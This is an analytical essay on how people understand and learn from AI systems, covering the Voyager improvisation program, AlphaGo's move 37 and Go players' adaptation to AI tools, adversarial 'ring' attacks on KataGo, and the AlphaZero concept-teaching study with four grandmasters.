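The philosopher Daniel Dennett's influential book *The Intentional Stance* (1987) distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. The physical stance uses its physical make-up and the laws of physics. The design stance uses what it was built to do, as when someone expects an alarm clock to ring at the set time. The intentional stance treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and expects it to act accordingly. Someone playing against a chess computer can't follow its calculations, but she can usefully assume that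 it wants to win and will notice an undefended queen. Dennett held that when this works reliably, there is no deeper fact about whether the thing *really* has beliefs.

If that is right, musicians might understand Voyager as well as they understand each other. In *George Lewis's Voyager*, Steinbeck describes the human and the computer as equal partners that must each analyse what they hear and produce their own material. Colton also points out that creative people, like creative machines, have unknowable processes.

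But Dennett's intentional stance is justified only if it helps predict behaviour, and it works less well for these two programs than for a chess computer, whose moves all serve one aim. When Voyager has produced a melody from random numbers, imagining an aim behind it doesn't help a player predict the next one. Where she can predict the program, she can do so at least as well by knowing that it averages her loudness and sometimes copies it. Speake's experience supports the stance even less. He looked for the logic a human partner would have had, but human partners don't suddenly forget everything they have heard in the middle of a performance, and no guess about what SpeakeSystem wanted would have led him to the reset function. Llano and colleagues suggest that the system could have told him about it before they started, but a written note could have done the same.

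On stage, Lewis treats Voyager as a colleague whose decisions he has to accept, but in the workshop he treats it as a device that picks up sound poorly. A guest soloist can only treat it as a colleague unless somebody tells her about its design.

Besides guessing at each other's aims, human musicians can rely on having similar bodies and training. A saxophonist has to breathe, so the others can hear roughly when a phrase must end, but Voyager's voices can go on for ever. A programmer can partly make up for the lack of shared training. Steinbeck hears in Voyager the textures of the Association for the Advancement of Creative Musicians, the Chicago collective in whose tradition he places it, and a player from that tradition would find it easier to follow. In *Forager*, Lewis gave the humans and the machine a shared vocabulary.

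Human partners can explain what they played, but their explanations are less reliable than they sound. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. When the researchers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned the position. A drummer's explanation of why he stopped playing in the second chorus may be just as unreliable.

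But answering for something involves more than explaining it. If a singer complains that the drummer drowned her out, he can apologise and play more softly tomorrow, and if he doesn't, she can find another drummer. None of this requires him to know why he played so loudly. Miller notes that Voyager builds up no profile of the people it plays with. A complaint about tonight's performance won't change tomorrow's unless Lewis or one of his engineers changes the program, so they are the ones who answer for it. The intentional stance may well be enough for getting through a concert, but a player who wants to know why the concert went wrong needs someone who knows the design, or a good log.

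### Artists who would rather not know

Some musicians don't see this as a shortcoming. Lewis would have little use for a partner that did as it was told and justified every note. He told Communications of the ACM that he wrote Voyager to find out how a computer would improvise, and that he wanted its playing to be "worth interacting with" even though no person was directing it. Miller recounts Lewis's long-standing complaint that people use "interactivity" to mean retrieving information when it ought to mean dialogue.

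Emilio Guarino, a double bass player, said something similar about a newer machine-learning system he played with at concerts for the opening of MIT's new museum. He said it sometimes echoed the musicians' notes in a very different sound and sometimes came back with "something completely weird and abstract". He had never heard it do the same thing twice, which was why he found it interesting to improvise with. This is believable, because he would have nothing to react to if he could predict every reply. Machover, who composed the piece and so is hardly a neutral judge, said the system's surprising but relevant material led the musicians in directions they would not otherwise have taken.

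Other artists have found unexplained ideas a burden. The writers of *Beyond the Fence*, a stage musical made with the help of several creative programs, had to search through what they guessed were a thousand pages of computer-generated tunes for fragments they could use. Llano and colleagues report that the writers called the collaboration "incredibly frustrating" at times and hoped future artists would have more control. An improviser can let a bad idea pass in a few seconds, but the writers had to read each tune and decide whether to keep it, and the programs could not indicate which ones were worth considering.

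## AlphaGo and the Go players who learned from its moves

Board game moves are recorded, so professional Go players have had ten years to study the most famous one a machine has made. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, and won four. The famous move was the 37th of the second game.

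### Move 37

Go players count lines inwards from the edge of the board. By convention, stones on the third line secure territory along the side, and stones on the fourth build influence towards the centre. Lee had a stone on the fourth line, and AlphaGo placed one diagonally above it, on the fifth. Players call this a shoulder hit and often use it against stones on the third line. Against a stone on the fourth line it looked bad, because the opponent can push along underneath and collect a lot of territory, while the attacker gets only vague influence in the centre.

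One commentator on the English broadcast called it a very strange move, and the other thought it was a mistake. Lee took more than twelve minutes to reply. Fan Hui, the European champion, had lost to an earlier version of AlphaGo and was now advising DeepMind. He told Wired that this was "not a human move" and that he found it beautiful. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, maintains that the move decided the game. In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), he writes that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. He is not a neutral judge, and it is difficult to attribute a win to one move, but professionals did come to think the move was good.

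Move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol seemed to be the program's own idea, since nobody at DeepMind had asked for it or played Go well enough to foresee it. David Silver, who led the research, later looked up the program's estimate of the chance that a human would play the move, which was one in ten thousand.

### How the program chose it

The one-in-ten-thousand figure came from the part of AlphaGo that imitated people. DeepMind trained a "policy network" on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players (*Nature*, 2016). Given a position, it estimates how likely such a player is to choose each legal move. A second network, the "value network", learned from games the program played against itself, and estimates who will win. The figure therefore measures how unusual the move was, not how good it was.

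A search combines the two networks by trying out possible continuations, thousands of them for each move. It prefers first moves with a high score, which is the average result of the continuations tried so far plus a bonus:

bonus = c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here P is the policy network's probability for the move, N is the number of continuations tried so far, n is the number of those that began with this move, and c is a constant, which the paper sets at 5. The bonus starts out large for moves that people often play and close to zero for moves that they almost never play. It shrinks as the search tries the move and grows while the search tries other moves instead.

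Suppose that results run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. A conventional move has a P of 0.4 and averages 0.05. A strange move has a P of 0.0001, and since the search hasn't tried it, its average counts as 0. After 10,000 continuations, nearly all of them from the conventional move, the scores are about 0.07 and 0.05, so the search still ignores the strange move. At 20,000 they would be 0.064 and 0.071, so by then the search has tried it. If the positions it leads to turn out to be worth 0.10, the strange move now has the better average and the search keeps coming back to it. AlphaGo finally plays whichever move it has tried most often. (The version that played Lee was stronger than the one in the paper, so these invented numbers only illustrate the principle.)

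AlphaGo's search can hardly have worked out what the stone played at move 37 would be doing a hundred moves later, though Hassabis calls the move a display of "incredible foresight". The judgement that the stone was worth placing there must have come largely from the value network. An engineer could use the logs to find out how often the search tried the move and how well it did, but not what the value network had detected, much as the courier firm's log recorded the driving times but not the ring road.

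### Learning from the moves, and from the tools

At first players could study only AlphaGo's moves, because DeepMind did not release its code. In May 2017 DeepMind published fifty games that AlphaGo had played against itself, then retired the program. Professionals argued heatedly about the reasons for its moves. Late that year volunteers released Leela Zero, an open-source program of similar design, and others built study tools with it. A player could now load one of her own games and see the program's candidate moves, the estimated winning chances after each, and the predicted continuation. If she disagreed, she could try her own move and see the replies that exploited its weaknesses.

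Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, used this sequence of events to find out which helped more. They took 1.3 million moves that 357 Korean professionals had played between January 2014 and March 2020, and had Leela Zero choose a move in each position. Then they measured how much worse the human's move was. For example, if Leela Zero estimates a player's chance of winning at 55 per cent after its own move and 51 per cent after hers, the gap is four points. The average gap was about three and a half points.

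The gap hardly changed in the nineteen months after AlphaGo beat Lee. Once the tools came out, it narrowed markedly in the first fifty moves, but not visibly from move 51 to move 140, when games no longer resemble one another.

A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a talented new generation, so Shin and colleagues also looked at professionals who were in the army. South Korean men have to serve 18 to 24 months, and these players had little chance to study with the programs. After the programs appeared, players with access improved by 0.278 points per move more than the conscripts, a small difference that adds up over the dozens of moves in an opening. When only AlphaGo's moves were available, the difference was 0.076 points, which could easily be chance. The researchers also checked players who had served in 2015, before AlphaGo, and found no sign that military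 service itself had made their moves worse.

They conclude that professionals learned from the AI's "reasoning processes" and not from its actions alone. The evidence that the tools helped is fairly good, but the evidence that the moves alone did not is weaker, because the estimate for the earlier period is so imprecise that the true effect could have been as large as the later one. The earlier period also doesn't isolate the effect of the moves, because the public could already get a program called Leela from February 2017, according to Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) in *The dual edges of AI*.

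"Reasoning" also overstates what the tools display, which is percentages and sequences of moves. Players may have improved because they could test their ideas against the tools as often as they liked. Leela Zero was also used both to train players and to score their moves, so a player who had memorised its usual openings would score well whether or not she understood them. The measure does reflect some real skill, since winners had smaller gaps than losers, but the difference was modest (3.43 points against 3.88).

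In a later study with other colleagues, Minkyu Shin and Jin Kim went further back, covering 5.8 million professional moves between 1950 and 2021. Players' decisions improved after superhuman programs arrived. Novel moves, which nobody in the records had played before in the same position, became more frequent and were associated with better play than before. The researchers suggest that the programs prompted players to break with tradition and explore, and that this may have improved their decisions. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but a player may have seen a program play a move that is new to the human record, so the move's novelty is poor evidence that the player came up with it.

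### Copying a move and understanding it

Copying is easiest to see in the corners of the board, where players have built up standard sequences called joseki over centuries. Choi and colleagues examined the first eight moves in each corner in more than 50,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. For years the four most popular sequences made up between 8 and 13 per cent of those played. After the programs came out, the top four's share rose to as much as 37 per cent. The new most popular sequence had almost never appeared before and soon accounted for 18.7 per cent alone. Choi and colleagues had no comparison group, but it is hard to think of another cause for such an abrupt change after years of stability.

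The best players converged the most. In 2021, ten sequences covered 66.8 per cent of choices by the top tenth of players and 52.6 per cent by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues think this is because AI does not explain its moves, so only strong players can work out what they mean and how to follow them up. That may be right, but the figures would look the same if the top players had simply spent more time memorising. According to Fanatical Futurist (2026), players now train to reproduce the AI's moves as closely as they can, even when they don't know the reasons for them.

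Players can copy a strong move without understanding it, but sometimes they do both. Professionals now play shoulder hits against fourth-line stones in their own games, in positions quite unlike the one in Lee's game, and can explain what they hope to gain. It is harder to tell whether a player understands a memorised sequence, because she may repeat it perfectly for years without anyone, including her, finding out until an opponent plays an unexpected move.

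Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, faced that test in July 2026, when he played three games in Seoul against KataGo, probably the strongest Go program. The games marked the tenth anniversary of Lee's match. Shin had a two-stone handicap, which Frank Lantz describes in *Go Lives* as roughly one extra move at the start. In the first game, KataGo played an unfamiliar move in the opening. Shin struggled to answer it, and he later lost the rest of his lead through a miscalculation.

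In the second game, Shin Jin-seo steered KataGo into a sequence professionals call the "AlphaGo joseki". According to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*, the two sides played 53 moves in about five minutes and settled a quarter of the board. At that speed, he can't have worked out many of his moves during the game.

Shin's 102nd move is far better evidence of understanding than the 53 moves, because no memorised sequence could have covered the position. He had promised to avoid fights, but when a battle broke out in the centre, he cut a large white group in two instead of connecting his stones safely. KataGo estimated that fighting lowered his chances, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*, but he still won the game. He went on to win the third game and the match.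 It's impossible to tell how much of the understanding behind the cut he owed to machines.

Park Jung-sang, a professional who commentated on the match, believes that without ten years of training with AI, humans would have found even a three-stone handicap difficult. Nobody can test this now, because hardly any professionals have trained without AI.

### KataGo's weakness

KataGo came out in 2019, and professionals soon used it to practise and to analyse their games. Like AlphaGo, it combines a network with a search, but it learned by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat KataGo. This program could not read KataGo's weights, but it could give KataGo's network any position and see which moves the network favoured.

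The attacker first won almost on a technicality, by getting KataGo, which was playing without search, to pass too early and lose under the scoring rules. When the researchers blocked that method, the attacker found a better one. It gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from the outside. The ring can be captured like any other group if the opponent fills all the empty points beside it. But KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

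The attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 "visits", or steps of search, per move, which is enough to make it much stronger than any human. KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games when it used ten million visits per move, which would take a good home computer more than an hour per move. Yet the attacker is so bad at ordinary Go that human amateurs beat it.

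People can learn the strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, studied the attacker's games and then played the strategy without a computer's help. He won over 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on an internet server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional practically unbeatable. Others have since used the strategy against several other leading programs.

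KataGo's developer, David Wu, tried to fix the problem by starting a small fraction of its training games (0.08 per cent at first) from positions containing such rings. The original attack soon stopped working. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further against a repaired version of KataGo, the attacker won 47 per cent of 400 games using a slightly different ring.

Some of the same researchers then looked for a more general fix. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, retrained the attacker against three kinds of defence. A KataGo network from May 2024, which had been trained on many more rings, lost 56 per cent of its games. A version that the researchers had put through nine rounds of attack and defence lost 42 per cent. The third, a new program, used a different type of network, a transformer, in case KataGo's type was too focused on small areas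 of the board to follow a long ring. It lost 78 per cent. All three programs searched heavily, with 65,536 visits per move.

The repairs made new attacks harder to find, and the two KataGo versions that had practised on rings coped well with similar ones. But they could still lose to a ring of another size, or one with a different group inside. People hardly notice such variations, and Tseng and colleagues say the defence is easy to teach to a novice. By the test of reuse, the novice has understood something about rings that KataGo did not learn from its training.

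The cause is still uncertain. Wu suggested that networks like KataGo's learn to judge whether a group is safe by a local method, which breaks down on large groups. But the transformer lost too, which is evidence against blaming that type of network. Tseng and colleagues now suspect training by self-play, in which a program plays only opponents that share its blind spots. Wang and colleagues also compared KataGo's activations on a position containing a ring with its activations on the same position after one stone was changed to break the ring. The clearest differences were in a few places in one layer, and the extra training had altered the same places. This is a promising lead, but they didn't report intervening on those places to test whether they cause the misjudgement.

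### What years of study had missed

Experts had been studying KataGo's play for about three years when the attack appeared, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the flaw before. This is unsurprising because professionals knew KataGo from its analysis of games in which both sides were trying to play well, and rings of this sort almost never come up in those games. Their understanding of the program was a good guide to such games but had never been tested on other kinds. It presumably included the belief that KataGo is far better than any human at judging whether a group will live, which is true nearly all the time.

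Lee had come across something similar in the fourth game in 2016, the one he won. AlphaGo put the chance of a human playing his 78th move at one in ten thousand, too. The program replied badly and lowered its estimate of its chances of winning only some moves later. But people couldn't tell from one upset in which positions to distrust the program.

KataGo's percentages don't explain much about why a move is good. Leaving Black at 99 per cent is never much of a reason, and in a ring position the number can also be badly wrong. A player who has her own reasons for a move has some chance of noticing the error.

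The attack also suggests that people can learn a lot about a system without seeing inside it, if they choose the inputs well. Wang and colleagues' attacker found the flaw because it went looking for trouble, which someone who studies a program in order to play better has little reason to do. (Researchers have since tried the other route in chess, by teaching four grandmasters concepts they had extracted from inside a network.)

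### Ten years on

Shin Jin-seo spent months studying KataGo before the 2026 match. Afterwards, he said in The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) that its weakness is being "too perfect", because it doesn't take desperate risks even when it is behind. This fits how KataGo searches for moves. The search assumes that an opponent will reply much as KataGo would, so a bluff that works only against weaker players appears to gain nothing.

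Shin's view of KataGo is a professional's working model and probably a useful one, though "too perfect" is an odd description of a program with KataGo's record against rings. (The latest network Tseng and colleagues tested was from May 2024, so we don't know how the version Shin faced would have done in their tests.) Shin said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently even with two stones, and before the match he had called winning an even game "currently impossible", as International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* reports.

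Hassabis still describes move 37 as a creative spark, but he now says that true invention would take more, such as creating a game as deep and elegant as Go. In Boden's terms, the move was exploratory, because it broke a convention of good play while keeping to the rules. Hassabis is asking for something closer to transformational creativity.

Lee, who has retired, returned in March 2026 to the hotel where he had lost to AlphaGo, to demonstrate a Go program for a start-up. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go* quotes him as saying that people once competed against AI and are now entering "an era of collaboration". For most players, the collaboration is rather one-sided. A commenter on *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that the programs don't communicate off the board, and that their strength makes them worse partners for reviewing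 a game. A human teacher can explain why a move was bad, but KataGo only shows a lower estimated chance of winning and the moves that refute it.

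## AlphaZero and the four grandmasters taught its concepts

Like KataGo, chess programs are bad at explaining themselves, but researchers can search a program's network for ideas and try to teach them to people. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, did this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess. They tried to teach its ideas to four of the strongest players in the world. PNAS published a revised version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, in March 2025.

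AlphaZero is AlphaGo's successor and also combines a neural network with a search. Unlike AlphaGo, it was not trained on human games. It started from the rules and improved by playing against itself.

### What only the machine knows

Schut and colleagues picture two overlapping circles, one containing what people know about chess (H) and the other what AlphaZero knows (M). Ideas that both have, such as the importance of controlling the centre, are in the overlap. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, had already found many of these in the network, even though it had learned nothing from people. Schut and colleagues were looking for the rest of M, which they write as M − H. Their standard example is AlphaGo's move 37.

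"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" lists three possible sources of superhuman play: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning with familiar knowledge, and knowledge that people don't have. It sets computing power aside and treats the other two as superhuman knowledge. A grandmaster might learn a new idea in an afternoon, but she will never learn to examine ten thousand continuations before each move. When she misses a move that AlphaZero finds, it is hard to tell which of the three she lacked, and much of the disagreement about the study stems from this difficulty.

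### From a line of play to a concept vector

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for a task, with everything irrelevant removed. They assume that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, called a concept vector. The researchers in the courier example knew what to compare because they already suspected that exits mattered. Nobody knew what to look for in AlphaZero, so Schut and colleagues took the comparison from the program's own search.

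They had AlphaZero play 1,308 games against itself. From these they took the 3,974 positions in which it disagreed about the best move with an earlier version of itself, 75 rating points weaker. Whatever made the difference in those positions, AlphaZero must have learned it late in training, when it was already very strong. In each position they took the line of play that AlphaZero judged best and contrasted it with lines from the same search that it judged clearly worse. They assumed that the best line contained more of some concept. (Or less of it, as when a plan avoids losing a piece, in which case they reversed the inequality below.) A computer then solved this problem:

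minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here v is the concept vector, z⁺ₜ is the list of activations in one layer of the network after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ is the same list for a worse line. The dot product multiplies two lists number by number and adds up the products, giving a score for how strongly the concept is present. The inequality requires the chosen line to score at least as high as the worse one at every step. ‖v‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the numbers in v, ignoring minus signs. Keeping that sum small tends to push most of the numbers to zero, so the vector relies on few activations.

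The formula as written has a useless solution, a vector of zeros, which satisfies every inequality and has the smallest possible norm. A working version has to require a margin, for instance that the chosen line score at least 1 higher.

Suppose a layer has only three activations. After one move they are 5, 6 and 1 in the chosen line and 2, 2 and 1 in the worse line. After two moves they are 1, 7 and 3 in the chosen line and 3, 3 and 2 in the worse line. The first activation is higher in the chosen line after one move but lower after two, so it is a poor guide. The second is 4 higher in the chosen line both times. The smallest vector that gives a margin of 1 is therefore (0, 0.25, 0), which gives the other two activations no weight.

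The vector has 16,384 numbers in layer 19, the layer that Schut and colleagues used most. To narrow down the possible vectors, they added worse lines that branch off at later moves, but one position still provides at most a few dozen inequalities. With so many more numbers than inequalities, it would be surprising if the computer didn't find a vector that satisfied them. It is harder to show that the vector means anything in other positions.

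Schut and colleagues first tried the method on ideas that people had already labelled. They learned vectors for strategic themes from part of a set of chess puzzles, and the inequalities held 92 per cent of the time on the puzzles they had kept back. When they pushed the network's activations slightly in the direction of a theme's vector, AlphaZero solved more of the puzzles on that theme. This is good evidence that those vectors capture something the network uses to choose its moves. They report this intervention only for the familiar themes, so the evidence that the new concepts influence AlphaZero's play is weaker.

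### Filtering out the flukes and the familiar ideas

Many of the vectors represented well-known ideas, or applied to a single position and no other. Schut and colleagues removed these with two filters.

The teachability filter tests whether another network can learn the concept. For each vector, the researchers searched AlphaZero's games for *prototypes*, positions in which the chosen line also scores higher on the vector than a worse line does. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, the latest one whose best moves matched the finished program's less than a fifth of the time. It trained on some of the prototypes, adjusting its weights to match AlphaZero's choices more closely, and was then tested on prototypes it had not seen. Because training on any positions from a stronger player's games might help, the researchers also trained a student on random positions from AlphaZero's games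 for comparison. The filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

After fifty passes through a small set of prototypes, students learned the surviving concepts to a level that had taken AlphaZero at least 10,000 rounds of self-play training. They improved more than students who had studied random positions. They also got better at positions unrelated to the concept, so part of what they learned was general chess skill.

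The novelty filter tests whether each concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human games. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from grandmasters' games and the same number from AlphaZero's games through AlphaZero's network and recorded the activations. They found the main directions in each set and tried to rebuild each concept vector from a limited number of them. A concept passed if the directions from AlphaZero's games gave the closer match however many directions they used. This removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the teachability filter. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the teachability filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

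Before filtering, they had used the same kind of recording to choose which layers to search. The *rank* of a set of activations is the number of independent directions needed to describe all of it. At layer 19, the activations from AlphaZero's games had a rank of 8,269 and those from the human games 7,857, about 5 per cent less. Before the network processed them, the positions had almost identical ranks (728 for AlphaZero's games and 730 for the human games), so the gap doesn't seem to come from AlphaZero's games being more varied.

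This is only a hint that AlphaZero has learned something new. Schut and colleagues informally use rank as a proxy for the number of concepts, but a direction in the activations need not match anything a chess player would recognise as an idea. The network also trained on AlphaZero's games, not human ones, so it may just make finer distinctions among familiar kinds of positions. And both the rank and the novelty score measure what turns up in grandmasters' games rather than what grandmasters know, and a player may know an idea for years but consider it too risky to try.

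### Five hours of chess lessons

The pupils were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all current or former holders of a world title. Each of them studied three or four concepts at home, in three phases:

1. They spent two hours on a set of puzzles, four for each concept, and wrote down their moves and their thoughts.
2. They spent an hour studying AlphaZero's preferred lines in the same puzzles.
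3. They spent two hours on new puzzles, again about four for each concept.

Nobody told the grandmasters which puzzles belonged together or what the concepts were. Schut and colleagues marked an answer correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's notes gave bad reasons for choosing it.

| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
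| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

The percentages come from the preprint. The counts in the PNAS version match them except for the fourth player's final score, which is printed as 7 of 15, or 47 per cent. The journal also lists this player's improvement as 6 points, which fits 7 of 16, so one of the two figures is probably a slip. The researchers don't print a total, but the rows show that the four players together found 13 of 52 moves before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it, or 24 of 51 if the journal's count is right. The first player accounts for five of the eleven additional correct moves and the fourth for only one.

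Scores rose for eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error, a measure of how much chance could have shifted the average, of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because by the usual formula, thirteen whole-number changes with this pattern and average can't have one much below 0.3. Even at 0.3 the gain is unlikely to be pure luck, but the evidence is much weaker than it would be at 0.12.

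### A bishop takes a detour

One concept that a grandmaster apparently learned involves an odd bishop move. Chess players name each square by a letter, from a to h starting on White's left, and a number, counting from White's side of the board. On the ninth move of one puzzle, the grandmaster put White's bishop on e3, a natural way to bring it into play. AlphaZero puts it on g5 instead. Black can then attack it by moving a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3 anyway.

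White and Black have each used an extra move, and the only change is that Black's pawn now stands on h6. In one of the lines AlphaZero calculated, the players exchange knights in the centre, White's queen captures a pawn there, and White then lets Black take the queen in return for a knight and a bishop. A queen is usually counted as 9 points and a knight and a bishop as 6 together, but White stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, whereas White would be lost if the pawn were still on h7.

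After studying these lines, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever" because the pawn on h6 spoils Black's plan to advance the f-pawn and also gives White's g-pawn something to attack. The grandmaster could explain why the move works, which Cohen could never do for AARON's colours.

But it explains only one move, and the concept is supposed to cover more. In another puzzle with the same concept vector, White makes a quiet queen move and later pushes a pawn that stood in front of the white king. The grandmaster found this plan "not natural". The same player solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of the four afterwards. Both correct answers were bishop moves. One forces an enemy rook into passive defence, and the other stops White's pawns from advancing.

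Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear what these moves have in common. They suggest that the concept uses tactical tricks and the opponent's weaknesses to improve one's own pieces and hold back the other side's, but that would describe a lot of good chess. Their graph of how AlphaZero's concepts relate to familiar ones connects this concept to gaining space and to recapturing pieces. According to the 2023 version of their paper, the graph contains 29 per cent of all possible connections, so these two don't narrow down the concept much.

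### A concept that the grandmaster did not learn

Another concept is playing for space while a pawn behind, instead of hurrying to win the pawn back. In the first phase, one grandmaster found AlphaZero's move, a pawn advance on the king's side, but missed the slow build-up with the queen that should follow. In the third phase, AlphaZero's move was a pawn advance on the far left of the board. The grandmaster rejected it because Black could answer with a rook move to try to keep the extra pawn. AlphaZero allows the rook move because it leaves the rook badly placed, then pushes its own pawn two squares further to break up Black's pawns.

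Schut and colleagues conclude that the grandmaster did not learn this concept. They think people and AlphaZero weigh features of a position differently, with people worrying more about lost pawns and unsafe kings. That is plausible, but the grandmaster had considered AlphaZero's move and may have misjudged the position two or three moves later.

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, makes this objection to the study as a whole. The blogger argues that people often know a concept and spot it on the board, but choose another move because they overlook something later in the sequence. If so, the grandmasters mainly needed to calculate better. The bishop's detour fits this account rather well. Luring a pawn forward to create a weakness is an old trick, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge, and the hard part is seeing that the queen sacrifice at the end works. They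 would answer that the combination is new.

The grandmasters' notes from the third phase also support the blogger. The players often mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose a different one. Schut and colleagues attribute this to overthinking and suggest that the players had learned the concept but went back to strategies they knew better. The notes don't show which explanation is right, because a player who spotted the move but miscalculated it would write much the same thing.

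### What the higher scores mean

The study had no control group. After an hour with AlphaZero's solutions, the grandmasters may simply have learned to expect quiet, strange-looking moves, which would have raised their scores whatever the concept was. Schut and colleagues concede this but reply that players of this calibre always look for non-obvious ideas. The reply is fair, but it doesn't replace a comparison. They made one for the student networks by training some of them on random positions. They could have done the same for the grandmasters, without recruiting anyone else, by adding puzzles on concepts that the player had not studied. If scores had risen on those puzzles too, that would have suggested that the players had learned something general rather than the specific concept.

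The idea of judging a machine by what it can teach dates back to at least 1988, when the computer scientist Donald Michie described an "ultra-strong" learner as one that can pass on what it has learned in a form people can use, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recounts. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) tests whether people do better on new problems with a machine's explanations than by studying examples on their own. People practised on electrical circuits either alone, with explanations from a language model or with short explanations by experts, and then tried related problems in two other fields. The language model's explanations "do not yet suffice", according to the paper's subtitle. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) compares chains of learners that start from an AI's solutions with chains made up only of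 people. The grandmaster study has no comparison group that worked without AlphaZero's solutions, so it can't show how much the players would have improved without them.

Schut and colleagues' way of marking the answers is also flawed. In one endgame, AlphaZero pushes a pawn, forcing an immediate draw. A grandmaster objected that this was "practically definitely a wrong move", because other moves carried no risk and would have given the opponent a chance to go wrong. Like KataGo, AlphaZero evaluates moves as if the opponent were equally strong, so it treats all drawing moves alike. Schut and colleagues admit that another position had many other reasonable moves. A player who matched AlphaZero in puzzles like these would have passed the test of prediction without learning anything worth reusing.

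Some of the grandmasters' comments cast doubt on whether the ideas belong in M − H, the knowledge that machines have and humans lack. AlphaZero preferred a modest pawn move to a bishop sacrifice, and one grandmaster judged the move "technically strong" but still within a human perspective. Other comments described the ideas as new, and grandmasters are well placed to judge. But the players solved a quarter of the test puzzles before the lesson, even though those puzzles were also supposed to contain new ideas.

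A more direct test would have been to ask the grandmasters whether a position contained the concept. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes this test for an imaginary "superhuman chess concept". The machine would give examples and set quizzes to find the gaps in the pupil's understanding, and the pupil would then have to say whether new positions contain the concept. A grandmaster who could do that would have learned it, even if she miscalculated the moves that followed. AlphaZero can't set quizzes, but Schut and colleagues would like future players to be able to try their own moves against it and see its replies. Go professionals have been able to do that with other programs since 2017, and it appears to have helped them.

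Schut and colleagues looked only for concepts that correspond to a single direction in one layer of the network, so they would have missed any stored in a more complicated way. This doesn't count against the concepts they did find, but those come with no description, which is a more serious problem. They argue that describing the concepts in ordinary language would make them all sound old, and that a new concept might need a new word. They also point out that coaches already teach with sets of themed puzzles. But a coach knows the theme and can correct a pupil who draws the wrong lesson. A grandmaster who solves two of four puzzles might have acquired AlphaZero's concept, a similar human one, or a few separate tips.

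Schut and colleagues call the human study "preliminary" and its result a "proof of concept", which seems right. The study gives decent evidence that four excellent players learned something from an hour with AlphaZero, but much weaker evidence that they learned the particular concepts in the vectors or that no human had those concepts before. Improving on the study with the same program will be hard because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary. But the puzzles are public, and other researchers could start from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same design.

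### Looking for human ideas in another chess network

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (NeurIPS 2025, Creative AI track), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues adapted the L1 method to look for six human themes, such as control of the centre, in a different program. This program is a transformer with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level without any search. From its early layers, the researchers could identify which positions had a given theme with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but in the deeper layers accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent, which is not much better than guessing.

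They conclude that the deeper layers "drift toward alien representations". But layers close to the output need only what helps to pick a move, so the network may have dropped the information about the theme once it had used it. Schut and colleagues offered a similar explanation when they found that a layer near AlphaZero's output represented the pieces on the board slightly less accurately. Difficulty finding human concepts in a layer therefore doesn't show that superhuman ones have replaced them.

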